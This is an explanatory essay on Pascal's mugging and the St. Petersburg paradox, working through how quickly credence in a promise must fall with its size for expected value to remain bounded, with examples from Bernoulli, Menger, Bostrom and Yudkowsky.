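# How fast credence must fall as a promised payoff grows if expected value is to stay bounded

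## The promise, the price and who moves first

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A stranger asks for something small, such as the cash in a wallet, and promises an enormous good in return, without proof. The victim thinks he is almost certainly lying. But under a standard rule for choosing, the victim must weigh the size of the promised good against the chance of getting it, and should pay if the promise is large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that any chance of an infinite reward justifies betting on God. The mugger promises only finite amounts, so doubts about the arithmetic of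 infinity do not resolve the problem.

An obvious reply is that the more the stranger promises, the less anyone should believe him. This reply works only if belief falls quickly enough. If the stranger doubles his promise and the victim's belief drops by less than half, the doubled promise is the better offer. If belief drops by exactly half, the two offers are equally good, and if it drops by more than half, the doubled promise is the worse offer.

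### Credence and expected value

Credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.001 in a promise gives it one chance in a thousand of being kept. Credences follow the ordinary rules of probability.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson give the example of a bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5 dollars, and declining it has an expected value of 0. The rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which here is taking the bet.

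Part of the rule's appeal is that it works well over many plays. Gwern Branwen notes in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that, by the law of large numbers, a person who took the coin bet a thousand times would very probably finish about $4,500 ahead. This is weak support for using the rule in the mugging, because at a credence of one in a trillion, a victim would have to pay something like a trillion muggers to see one promise kept. Anyone who applies the rule here needs some other reason to trust it.

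The coin bet also depends on the assumption that the bettor values every dollar the same, however rich he is. That is roughly true for ten dollars but false for ten billion. Bostrom avoids this problem by having his victim count happy days of life instead of money. The victim's scale of value is linear in the good promised, so 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. It is also unbounded, meaning that every payoff has a finite value but a larger one is always possible.

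Diminishing returns alone would not protect the victim. If value rose only with the square root of the number of days, a stranger who wanted to promise 1,000 units of value would promise a million days instead of a thousand. It is therefore simplest to measure promises directly in units of value. Capping value is another way to keep expected value bounded, but the question here is what credence alone can do. For a family of probability assignments based on computer programs, Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that a computable measure of value has convergent expected values only if it has a cap.

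### The value of an offer

Let N be the claimed payoff, the amount of value that the mugger promises. Let w be the price, which is what the victim must give up to accept, in the same units. The credence function p(N) gives the victim's probability that the mugger delivers N, given that N is what he promised. The value of an offer is then

N × p(N),

the expected gain from accepting before the victim subtracts the price. This treats a broken promise as worth nothing. It also treats refusal as worth nothing, which leaves out any chance that the same reward arrives anyway.

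The victim should accept when N × p(N) is greater than w. Suppose the wallet's value, w, is one happy day, as in Bostrom's dialogue, and call that one unit. A promise of 1,000 units at a credence of one in 5,000 is worth 0.2 units, so the victim should keep the wallet. At a credence of one in 200, the same promise is worth 5 units, so the victim should hand over the wallet. If the offer is worth exactly w, the two options are equally good, and we can safely assume that the victim refuses.

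Dividing both sides by N shows that the victim can refuse only if p(N) is at most w/N. If the price is one unit, this limit is one in ten for a promise of 10 units, one in a million for a million units, and one in 10¹⁸ for 10¹⁸ units. Limits that low are hard to apply. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, points out that the difference between credences of 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁹ can separate a good deal from a bad one, and that people find it very hard to estimate such small probabilities. A promise of 10¹⁸ units has an expected value of 100 units at the higher credence and a tenth of a unit at the lower.

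Nothing the victim knows seems strong enough to justify setting p(N) to zero. Doing so would keep expected value bounded, since zero times any finite N is zero, but a credence of zero looks like complete certainty that the stranger will not deliver. Hájek and Jackson describe a principle called regularity, which reserves zero for impossibilities. Philosophers dispute it, partly because standard probability theory gives zero to some events that could happen, such as a radium atom decaying at exactly noon. Still, in most of the debate about the mugging, p(N) is assumed to be above zero for every N, and the question is how small it may or must become.

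The values of p(N) for different N need not add up to 1, because each is a probability "given that N is what he promised". For example, a parcel might have a 0.9 chance of arriving given that it is addressed to Paris, and also a 0.9 chance given that it is addressed to Lyon. These can add up to 1.8 because they are conditional on different addresses. Similarly, a victim could hold p(N) = 1/1,000 for every N without breaking any law of probability, though that may be a foolish thing to believe about strangers.

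The victim's probabilities for which promise the stranger will make must add up to 1, but the values of p(N) need not. The philosophers Hiller and Hasan (2023) maintain this distinction in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, but Branwen does not always do so. He argues that no minimum probability could hold for every possible offer, because infinitely many such probabilities would have to add up to a sensible total. This argument is sound if the probabilities concern which of infinitely many promises the stranger will make, but it fails for p(N). A victim who wants credence to fall as N grows therefore needs another reason.

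### Who moves first

Suppose first that the stranger must choose his promise before he learns anything about the victim. He promises 1,000 units. The victim considers what strangers in alleys usually deliver, puts the chance that this one will deliver at 1 in 5,000, and declines. The stranger may have guessed well or badly, but the victim judged the actual offer.

Bostrom's mugger reverses this order by getting his victim to state a probability before he names the payoff. In Russell's sequel, a gang does the same. They learn the victim's credence p, then promise slightly more than the price divided by p. If the wallet is worth one day of happy life, a promise of 1.5/p days gives the victim an expected return of fifty per cent. A victim who states a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is offered 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, and a more sceptical victim would be offered more.

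*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) reduces this to two games. In the first, you name a number, I name a number, and I win if mine is higher. In the second, you name n, I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. The games are the same, since m × 1/n exceeds 1 exactly when m exceeds n, and few people would agree to go first in either. The second game is the mugging with a price of one unit, where 1/n is the victim's stated credence and m is the mugger's promise. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal makes the same complaint when he says that "the person who goes second can always win".

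Another of Branwen's objections to giving a probability in advance is that the mugger's next statement could be anything, including a claim nobody can assess, such as one about whether a certain computer program will ever stop running. Restricting the promises to amounts of a known good deals with this objection but doesn't remove the advantage of moving second.

The victim can do better by holding a separate credence p(N) for each N instead of one for all. Any rule that makes p(N) smaller as N grows is a penalty on large promises. But if the mugger knows the whole function, he still moves second and can pick whichever N suits him. Suppose the price is one unit, and the victim gives a credence of 1/100 to promises of up to 50 units, 1/500 to promises above 50 and up to 1,000, and 1/N² to promises above 1,000.

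| Claimed payoff N | Credence p(N) | Value of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/100 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1/100 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 1/500 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 1/500 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1/500 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 1/4,000,000 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/10¹² | 0.000001 |

This victim turns down every small promise and every extravagant one, so the mugger promises 1,000 units. That offer is worth twice the price to the victim, and the mugger could have charged nearly two units for it. Deep suspicion of huge numbers did not protect the victim, who would still accept some promises of middling size. Against a mugger who knows the function, the victim is safe only if N × p(N) stays at or below w for every N.

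Keeping the credence function secret gives the victim limited protection, because his response to each promise is still predictable. The mugger can start low and raise the offer after each refusal. If the offer's expected value to the victim grows without limit as N rises, it will eventually exceed the price, even if the mugger never learns any of the victim's credences. He may also have met enough similar people to guess them.

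### A ceiling, a price and a total

Three questions about a credence function are easy to confuse: whether the value of a single offer has an upper bound as N grows, whether that bound is below the price, and whether the total over all possible payoffs is finite.

The expected value of the mugger's offer has a ceiling only if credence falls fast enough as the promise grows, and lowering credence by the same factor for every promise cannot make up for a fall that is too slow. Suppose the victim's credence that the mugger will deliver N units is p(N) = 1/(1,000 × √N). The offer is then worth √N/1,000, which exceeds a price of one unit once N is above a million. If the victim becomes a thousand times more suspicious of every promise, the value drops to √N/1,000,000, and the mugger needs an N above a trillion. He loses nothing by this, because a larger promise is no harder to make.

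Let p(N) = 100/(N + 1,000) instead. The value of an offer now rises towards a ceiling of 100 units without reaching it. This ceiling doesn't protect someone with a wallet worth one unit, who should accept a promise of as little as 11 units. Here, though, general suspicion works. If the victim divides every credence by a thousand, the ceiling falls to a tenth of a unit, and no promise can justify handing over the wallet.

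The total is the expected value of agreeing in advance to whatever the stranger says, before the victim knows which N he will name. It is the sum of each possible offer's value multiplied by the probability that the stranger makes that offer. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal guesses that the chance of a promise of N days is 1/2ᴺ, which makes small promises by far the most likely. With a flat credence of 1/1,000 in every promise, the total is 0.002 units. This is finite and far below the price, so the victim should refuse to agree in advance. The stranger then names 2,000 units. The victim had thought he was extremely unlikely to make this promise, but at a credence of 1/1,000 it is now worth 2 units, so the small total did not protect the victim from a promise chosen to suit the mugger.

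If no single offer is worth more than w, the average over everything one stranger might promise can't be worth more than w either, because the probabilities of his possible promises add up to 1. But if the victim adds up offers from endlessly many strangers at once, each worth half a unit, the total has no limit. The expected value of a single gamble can also be infinite even when each possible payoff contributes only a small amount. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing lottery from 1713, every possible prize adds the same modest amount to the expected value, and there is no largest prize, so the sum has no limit.

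## 1713 to 1934: the St. Petersburg game and the sum over all payoffs

The St. Petersburg game needs only a fair coin. A dealer tosses it until it first lands heads, and if that happens on toss k, the player receives 2ᵏ units. Heads on the first toss pays 2 units, a first heads on the second toss pays 4, on the third 8, and so on. The probability of winning exactly 2ᵏ is 1/2ᵏ, so each possible outcome adds

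2ᵏ × 1/2ᵏ = 1

to the expected value. The outcomes never run out, so the total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, has no limit, and someone who maximises expected value should pay any finite price to play once. Yet half of all games pay only 2 units, and three-quarters pay 4 or less, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out. Every prize is finite. To call the total infinite means only that it passes any finite number if we add up enough outcomes, though some later writers give the game a hyperreal value, an infinite number that obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

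The first version of the problem used a die. *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013) contains the letter of 1713 in which Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, posed it to his colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort. The player throws until a six comes up and receives 1 coin for a six on the first throw, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each throw doubles the prize but lowers its probability by only a sixth, so each outcome adds five-thirds as much to the expected value as the previous one. When Bernoulli tried a shortcut that had worked on an easier problem, he got an expected value of −1/4, which he took to mean "more than infinity".

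Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. With a coin, the probability of a prize halves whenever the prize doubles. If credence in the mugger's promise falls at the same rate, doubling the promise leaves its expected value unchanged.

The tail of the game, T(N), is the probability of receiving N or more. Take N = 1,000. The smallest prize of at least 1,000 is 1,024, or 2¹⁰, and the player wins that much or more if the first nine tosses all land tails, which has a probability of 1/512. In general, if 2ᵏ is the smallest prize that is at least N, then T(N) = 2/2ᵏ. Since 2ᵏ is at least N, the tail is at most 2/N. Since the next prize down, 2ᵏ⁻¹, is less than N, the tail is also more than 1/N. So for every N from 2 upwards,

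1/N < T(N) ≤ 2/N.

The game is therefore the oldest example of a probability that is inversely proportional to the payoff, to within a factor of two.

### A bank with a limit

Cramer answered that very large prizes shouldn't count in full. He thought that more than ten or twenty million coins would give him no extra pleasure, and he set the limit at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216 coins, to simplify the arithmetic. His prizes started at 1 coin instead of 2, so each of the first 24 outcomes added half a coin to the expected value, for a total of 12 coins. All the later outcomes together added 1 more, which made the game worth 13 coins.

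The same calculation works for a bank that cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the bank holds 2⁴⁰ units, about 1.1 trillion, and hands over everything if the first 40 tosses all land tails. The first 40 outcomes still add 1 unit each to the expected value. The remaining outcomes have a combined probability of 1/2⁴⁰ and each pays 2⁴⁰, so together they add 1, and the game is worth 41 units. Doubling the bank's holdings adds only 1 unit, and a bank with 2³³² units, which is close to 10¹⁰⁰, makes the game worth 333.

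An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts the limit on enjoyment instead. Someone who enjoys each tablespoon of ice cream equally up to the 32nd, and gets nothing from any more, should value a St. Petersburg game with prizes in tablespoons at 6 tablespoons.

Neither limit shows that the original game has a finite value. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that the original game must be worth at least as much as any version that stops early. The values of those versions grow past every finite number, so by their argument any finite price is worth paying to play the original game.

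The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because no one has an indefinitely large bank. But Hájek and Michael Smithson observed that the expected value stays infinite if the player gives the offer any fixed credence above zero. At a credence of one in a trillion, each outcome adds a trillionth of a unit to the expected value, and the sum of infinitely many trillionths is infinite.

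Doubt about whether the bank will pay keeps the expected value finite only if it grows fast enough with the prize. Suppose the chance that the bank honours a prize of 2ᵏ units is 1/k, so that it always pays when it owes 2 units, pays half the time when it owes 4, and pays one time in ten when it owes 1,024. The expected value is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. If the chance is 1/k² instead, the expected value is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 units. This does not require extreme doubt, since the chance that the bank honours a prize of 1,024 units is still one in a hundred.

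Nicolas Bernoulli preferred to ignore small probabilities. In 1728 he treated every probability of 1/32 or less as zero, which reduced the value of Cramer's game to 2 coins. He admitted that he couldn't say where the cutoff should be, since there was no good reason to discard a probability of 1/100 and keep one of 1/99. The French naturalist Buffon later set it at 1/10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. In the game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, Bernoulli's cutoff gives a value of 4 units and Buffon's gives 13, so the value depends almost entirely on an arbitrary cutoff.

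### Adding up the tail

Checking each outcome separately becomes awkward when a lottery has many possible payoffs. There is a simpler method for payoffs in whole numbers. Imagine that the lottery is a bundle of tickets, numbered from 1 upwards, and that ticket N pays one unit if the payoff is N or more. A payoff of 3 makes tickets 1, 2 and 3 pay, for 3 units in all, so the bundle always pays exactly what the lottery does. Ticket N pays one unit with probability T(N), so it is worth T(N). Adding up the tickets gives the tail-sum rule:

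total expected value = T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + …

Bernoulli's easier problem pays 1 coin if the first six comes on the first throw, 2 coins if it comes on the second, 3 if on the third, and so on. The player receives at least N coins if none of the first N − 1 throws is a six, so T(N) = (5/6)ᴺ⁻¹. The expected value is the sum 1 + 5/6 + 25/36 + … = 6, which matches the answer Bernoulli reached in 1714 by a different method.

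The rule also explains the 41 units. In the game with a bank of 2⁴⁰, tickets 1 and 2 are worth 1 unit each, tickets 3 and 4 half a unit each, tickets 5 to 8 a quarter each, and so on up to ticket 2⁴⁰. Later tickets are worthless. Ticket 1 adds 1 unit to the total, and so does each of the 40 groups after it, the first of which is ticket 2 alone. If payoffs are not whole numbers, rounding them down lowers the total by less than 1, so it can't turn an infinite total into a finite one.

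To show how fast the tail must fall for the total to be finite, the table gives the sum of T(1) to T(N) for four tails. Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which grows by about 2.3 each time N is multiplied by ten. The table uses T(N) = 1 where a formula is undefined or gives more than 1, which happens only at N = 1 or 2.

| Tail T(N) | Sum up to N = 10⁶ | Sum up to N = 10¹⁰⁰ | Sum over all N |
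|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N | 14.4 | 230.8 | no limit, grows like ln N |
| 1/(N ln N) | 4.42 | 7.23 | no limit, grows like ln ln N |
| 1/(N (ln N)²) | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1/N² | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Nobody could tell from the first million terms that the second tail has an infinite total and the third a finite one. The second sum eventually exceeds any number, but it reaches 10 only when N is about 10¹⁵⁹⁰, and 20 only when N has about 35 million digits.

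Splitting the sum at the powers of 2, so that the kth stretch runs from 2ᵏ⁻¹ to 2ᵏ, shows where the difference comes from. Each stretch has twice as many terms as the one before. With a tail of 1/N, the terms are half as large as in the stretch before, so every stretch adds about 0.69. With 1/(N ln N), the kth stretch adds about 1/k. With 1/(N (ln N)²), it adds about 1.44/k², and with 1/N² it adds about 1/2ᵏ.

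The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four terms, of the next eight, and so on. It grows like ln k, and since k grows like ln N, the second tail's sum grows like ln ln N. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 2 because each term 1/k² after the first is less than 1/(k − 1) − 1/k, and these differences add up to 1 − 1/k through the kth term.

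The doubtful bank gives examples of the two middle rows. If it honours a prize of 2ᵏ with probability 1/k, the lottery's tail falls as 1/(N ln N), and if the probability is 1/k², it falls as 1/(N (ln N)²).

### Markov's inequality

A finite total also limits how likely any large payoff can be. For every N,

N × T(N) ≤ total expected value.

This is Markov's inequality, and the tickets give a quick proof. The tail never rises as N grows, so each of the first N tickets is worth at least T(N). Together they are worth at least N × T(N), so N × T(N) can't exceed the value of the whole bundle. If a lottery has an expected value of 5 units, for example, the chance that it pays 1,000 units or more is at most 1 in 200.

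If the total is finite, N × T(N) must shrink towards zero as N grows. The payoffs of N or more have a combined probability of T(N), so they contribute at least N × T(N) to the total. When the total is finite, the payoffs below N eventually account for nearly all of it, so the contribution from the larger payoffs shrinks to zero. N × T(N) is no larger than that contribution, so it must shrink to zero too. In the St. Petersburg game, N × T(N) never drops below 1, so the total is infinite.

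The converse is false, because N × T(N) can shrink to zero even when the expected value is infinite. Suppose the chance T(N) that a lottery pays N or more is 1/(N ln N). Then N × T(N) is 1/ln N, which is about 0.07 at a million and 0.004 at 10¹⁰⁰, but the lottery's expected value is infinite. N × T(N) is the expected value of a side bet that pays N if the lottery pays N or more, and nothing otherwise, so these bets are worth less as N grows.

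One large payoff from the lottery wins every side bet up to its size, so the values of these bets add up. The values of a stranger's possible offers do not, because he makes only one of them.

### Bernoulli's logarithm and Menger's reply

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, kept the probabilities but changed the measure of value. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954), he argued that people should weigh a prize by its utility, or usefulness to them, instead of its amount. He supposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, so one ducat has a hundred times as much utility for someone with 100 ducats as for someone with 10,000. Adding up many small gains then makes utility grow as the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

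Bernoulli used Cramer's prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which are one ducat doubled 0, 1, 2, 3 or more times. The chance of N doublings or more is 1/2ᴺ, so by the tail-sum rule the expected number of doublings is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. For a player who owns nothing else, the game is therefore worth one ducat doubled once, or 2 ducats. Bernoulli calculated that it would be worth about 3 ducats to someone who owned 10, about 4 to someone who owned 100, and about 6 to someone who owned 1,000. Cramer had made a similar suggestion ten years earlier, finding that the game is worth a little less than 3 coins if the pleasure of money grows with its square root.

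These sums agree well with what people would pay, but they depend on the particular prizes. The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger published a reply in 1934 that he had essentially finished by 1923, by his own account in *The role of uncertainty in economics* (1979). He kept the coin but raised the prizes, so that a first heads on toss k multiplies the player's wealth by e raised to the power 2ᵏ, where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Someone with 100 ducats wins about 639 ducats if the first heads comes on toss one, 5,360 on toss two, 298,000 on toss three and 889 million on toss four. The gain in logarithmic utility is 2ᵏ, so each outcome again adds 1 to the expected utility, which has no limit.

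The same trick works against any unbounded utility function. *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters 2011) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 summary of the proof. If utility grows without limit as money increases, then for every k some amount of money has a utility of 2ᵏ. If that amount is the prize for heads on toss k, the expected utility is infinite. A capped utility function avoids this problem, because no average of its values can exceed the cap. Seidl (2012) credits Menger with first seeing that a bound on utility is necessary and sufficient.

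Peters disputes this because Menger left out the price of the ticket. He argues that a player with logarithmic utility should refuse to play at some finite price, whichever way the price is counted. As the price approaches everything the player owns, the utility lost by paying it grows without limit. Under Bernoulli's rule, which counts that loss before any winnings arrive, the player should never pay his whole fortune. If we instead subtract the price from the winnings first, Peters finds that the player should pay any price below about 7.4 times his wealth, because his wealth plus the smallest prize, which is about 6.4 times his wealth, would cover it.

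Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies by distinguishing how much a player would pay for a ticket, which his wealth limits, from how large a guaranteed prize he would need to give up a free ticket. In Menger's game, no guaranteed prize is large enough, and Varma is right that Menger's theorem still holds. Peters's point matters for someone about to spend everything he has. But the mugger asks for a wallet, which has a fixed and modest value to the victim, and an infinite expected utility outweighs any finite loss.

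Menger's argument requires the player to declare a utility function before the designer of the game chooses prizes to suit it, just as Bostrom's mugger chooses a promise after he hears the victim's credence. If the designer has to choose first, then whatever finite prizes he attaches to the coin tosses, some unbounded utility function grows slowly enough to keep the expected utility finite, as the logarithm does for the original game.

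The designer of the St. Petersburg game can attach an enormous prize to the fortieth toss without making the game any less likely to last that long, because the coin fixes the probabilities. No coin fixes the probability that the mugger will pay, so his victim is free to assign lower probabilities to larger promises.

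## 2007 to 2009: why credence that falls slower than 1/N always loses

The victim could set those probabilities using Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It gives a hypothesis a probability of about 1/2ᵏ before any evidence comes in, where k is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the hypothesis. Larger numbers usually take longer to describe, so this rule tends to give larger promises lower probabilities. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that these probabilities fall far too slowly, because a payoff can grow much faster than the length of its description.

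His examples use a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 layers, each the exponent of the one below it. Suppose each extra arrow lengthens the program by eight bits, which divides the probability by 256. The second arrow multiplies the payoff by about 282 billion, so it multiplies the expected value by about 1.1 billion. The third arrow divides the probability by 256 again, but the payoff now has far too many digits to write out.

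In Yudkowsky's story, the stranger makes a threat instead of a promise. Unless he gets five dollars, he will use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Describing a world with such powers takes a long program, so the threat is extremely improbable, but the reduction in probability is the same whatever number he names. Even a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters would make almost no difference to a number that size. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that simply followed the calculation. He considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory, but called this a hack. It would also penalise the hypothesis that galaxies are real, since they take far more computing than lights on a painted backdrop. According to the page on Pascal's mugging at LessWrong, an online forum, the economist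 Robin Hanson suggested penalising hypotheses that put one person in a unique position to affect very many others.

The first post in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 LessWrong discussion, points out that a victim can deal with threats by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail. That commitment doesn't help against a stranger who offers a reward.

### How Pascal loses his wallet

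In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring him double its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and he also refuses ten times its value. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal says 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's value. At that credence, the offer's expected value is twice what the wallet is worth.

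At this point, Pascal's lower credence in larger promises is enough to justify refusing. His wallet holds 10 livres. He might give a credence of 1 in 1,000 to getting 100 livres back, but he gives a much lower credence to getting 20,000, and he doubts that the mugger has that much money. He can refuse as long as his credence in the larger payoff is at most 1 in 2,000, which is only half his credence in the smaller one.

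The mugger then removes the reason for the penalty by saying that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can produce any finite amount of value by magic, so it no longer matters how much money he has. Pascal's credence that he has these powers is 10⁻¹⁵. The mugger asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he might make tonight, however generous. Pascal thinks that if the mugger is telling the truth about the magic, he might well be telling the truth about this too, so he lowers his credence only by a factor of ten, to 10⁻¹⁶.

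At that credence, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of one day, which is what the wallet is worth to Pascal. The mugger instead promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days. Subtracting the wallet's value leaves an expected gain of 99 days. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

The arithmetic is correct. Pascal lost when he gave a single credence, 10⁻¹⁶, that the mugger would keep any promise, whatever its size. Such a mugger would keep a promise of 10 days, a promise of 10¹⁸ days and every other promise, so Pascal's credence in each one must be at least as high as his credence in all of them together. Unless the size of the promise itself changes his mind about the mugger, p(N) is therefore at least 10⁻¹⁶ for every N.

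If N is the promised payoff measured in wallets, Pascal's credence without the magic might be 1/(10N²). This gives 1 in 1,000 for ten times the wallet, as he said, and 1 in 40 million for 2,000 times. The magic adds the floor of 10⁻¹⁶ to each credence.

| Claimed payoff N | Value of the offer without the magic | Value of the offer with the magic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
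| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 100 |

The floor makes no visible difference to ordinary promises. The value of an offer keeps falling until N is about 32 million, then starts to rise. For very large promises, Pascal's steep penalty barely affects his credence, which is practically constant.

The person who started the 2010 discussion thinks the floor is reasonable because the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount. On this view, belief should depend on whether the magic exists, not on how much of it he promises to use. A commenter disagrees. Suppose Pascal assigns a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ to the mugger keeping any promise, and the mugger then promises to do an easy card trick. The chance that he keeps this promise is much closer to 0.8 than to 10⁻³⁰. The commenter concludes that a probability for "any promise" must be an average over many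 possible promises, and that Pascal should revise it when he learns which one the mugger has made.

That is right if the question is whether the mugger will keep whichever promise he makes. If there is one chance in 1,000 that he will promise a card trick, the probability is at least 0.0008, but we learn nothing from this about promises of extra life. The mugger, however, asked how likely it is that he has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise. As another participant replied, a card trick done by real magic is still extremely unlikely.

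Pascal could still treat the size of the promise as evidence about the mugger. To refuse 10¹⁸ days, he needs his credence in a generous magician to drop from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁸ when he hears the number. It will if a fraud is a hundred times as likely as a real magician to promise that much, which is plausible. But for a promise of 10³⁰ days, a fraud must be 10¹⁴ times as likely to make it, and this factor must grow in proportion to N.

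Another commenter would assign zero credence to anyone having the power to produce unlimited amounts of value. This is consistent with positive credence in each particular amount, as long as those credences shrink towards zero. But it violates the principle of regularity, since such a power doesn't seem impossible.

### Every price loses to some promise

A constant floor on credence is the simplest losing case. More generally, if N × p(N) has no upper limit, then for every price w there is some N for which the offer is worth more than w.

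No price w is safe. If one were, N × p(N) would be at most w for every N, but we assumed that N × p(N) has no upper limit.

The mugger has infinitely many winning promises to choose from, because if only finitely many offers were worth more than w, the best of them would set an upper limit for all offers. He can also demand more than a wallet, since the result holds however much he demands. Someone with 20,000 happy days left, or about 55 years, should give up all of them for a promise of more than 2 × 10²⁰ days at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶.

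The winning promise gets larger as credence falls faster. Suppose that p(N) is 10⁻¹⁶ divided by N raised to some power a, where a is less than 1. The value of the offer is then

N × p(N) = 10⁻¹⁶ × N^(1 − a),

which is more than one unit when N is above 10^(16/(1 − a)). If a is 0, credence is constant and the mugger needs more than 10¹⁶. If a is 0.5, the exponent doubles to 32, and if a is 0.99, it is 1,600. The last row of the table uses a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ × (ln N)/N, which falls faster than any of these once N is large. The offer is then worth 10⁻¹⁶ × ln N, so the mugger needs ln N to be above 10¹⁶.

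| Credence p(N) | Value of the offer | N that beats a price of 1 | The same, if every credence is 1,000 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ × N | above 10¹⁶ | above 10¹⁹ |
| 10⁻¹⁶ / N^0.5 | 10⁻¹⁶ × N^0.5 | above 10³² | above 10³⁸ |
| 10⁻¹⁶ / N^0.99 | 10⁻¹⁶ × N^0.01 | above 10¹⁶⁰⁰ | above 10¹⁹⁰⁰ |
| 10⁻¹⁶ × (ln N)/N | 10⁻¹⁶ × ln N | above e^(10¹⁶) | above e^(10¹⁹) |

The number e^(10¹⁶) has about 4.3 quadrillion digits, but the mugger can name a larger number without writing it out, so the last victim is still vulnerable in practice. A tower of five 3s is larger than even e^(10¹⁹). If the offer were worth only 10⁻¹⁶ × ln ln N, a tower of six 3s would be enough. Taking further logarithms makes the value grow more slowly, but it still has no upper bound.

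A mugger has time to make only finitely many promises in one evening, so one of them must have the highest expected value. That limit does not protect a victim who would hand over his money for a promise worth far less.

It can be hard to tell from a few doublings whether a credence function keeps expected value bounded. If credence never drops by more than a factor of 1.9 when the promise doubles, each doubling makes the offer at least 5 per cent more valuable. An offer worth 10⁻¹⁶ units at N = 1 is then worth more than one unit after at most 719 doublings, when N is about 10²¹⁶. If we know only that credence drops by less than half at each doubling, the offer's value may or may not be bounded. Credence of 10⁻¹⁶ × (ln N)/N meets this condition once N is large, and the offer's value grows without limit. Credence of 100/(N + 1,000) also meets it, but the offer is never worth more than 100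 units, because the gains from each doubling shrink quickly enough to limit their total.

Doubt about how fast credence should fall makes things worse for the victim. Suppose he is almost sure that it should fall as 1/N², but gives one chance in a trillion to the view that it should fall as 1/√N. If he averages the two, weighted by his confidence in each, p(N) is at least 10⁻¹²/√N, and the offer is worth at least 10⁻¹² × √N. Any promise above 10²⁴ units is then worth more than the one unit he would give up. For large enough promises, the slowest rate of decline to which he gives any credence determines what he does.

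Maximizing expected value can be impossible even if nobody is trying to cheat. A commenter in the 2010 discussion imagines a reformed mugger who wants nothing in return and will grant, once only, whatever amount of value you ask for. If N × p(N) has no upper limit, then for every request there is another with a higher expected value, so no request has the highest.

### One promise is enough

The mugger needs to win only once, so the victim is safe only if N × p(N) is at most w for every N. A low average is not enough. For example, the victim might use the earlier credence function of 1/(10N²) but add 10⁻¹⁶ when N is a power of ten, perhaps because they think a real magician would deal in round numbers. The average offer over all whole numbers up to 10¹⁸ is then worth about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ units, but the mugger will offer 10¹⁸, which is worth 100 units.

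Probabilities based on simplicity have the same weakness. Some enormous numbers, such as 3↑↑↑3, have very short descriptions, so their probability is far above 1/N, and the mugger can pick one of them. One commenter in the discussion claims that Occam's razor already limits the probability of a statement involving a number N to at most 1/N. This is roughly right for most numbers, because there are too few short programs for a typical number to have a description much shorter than its own digits.

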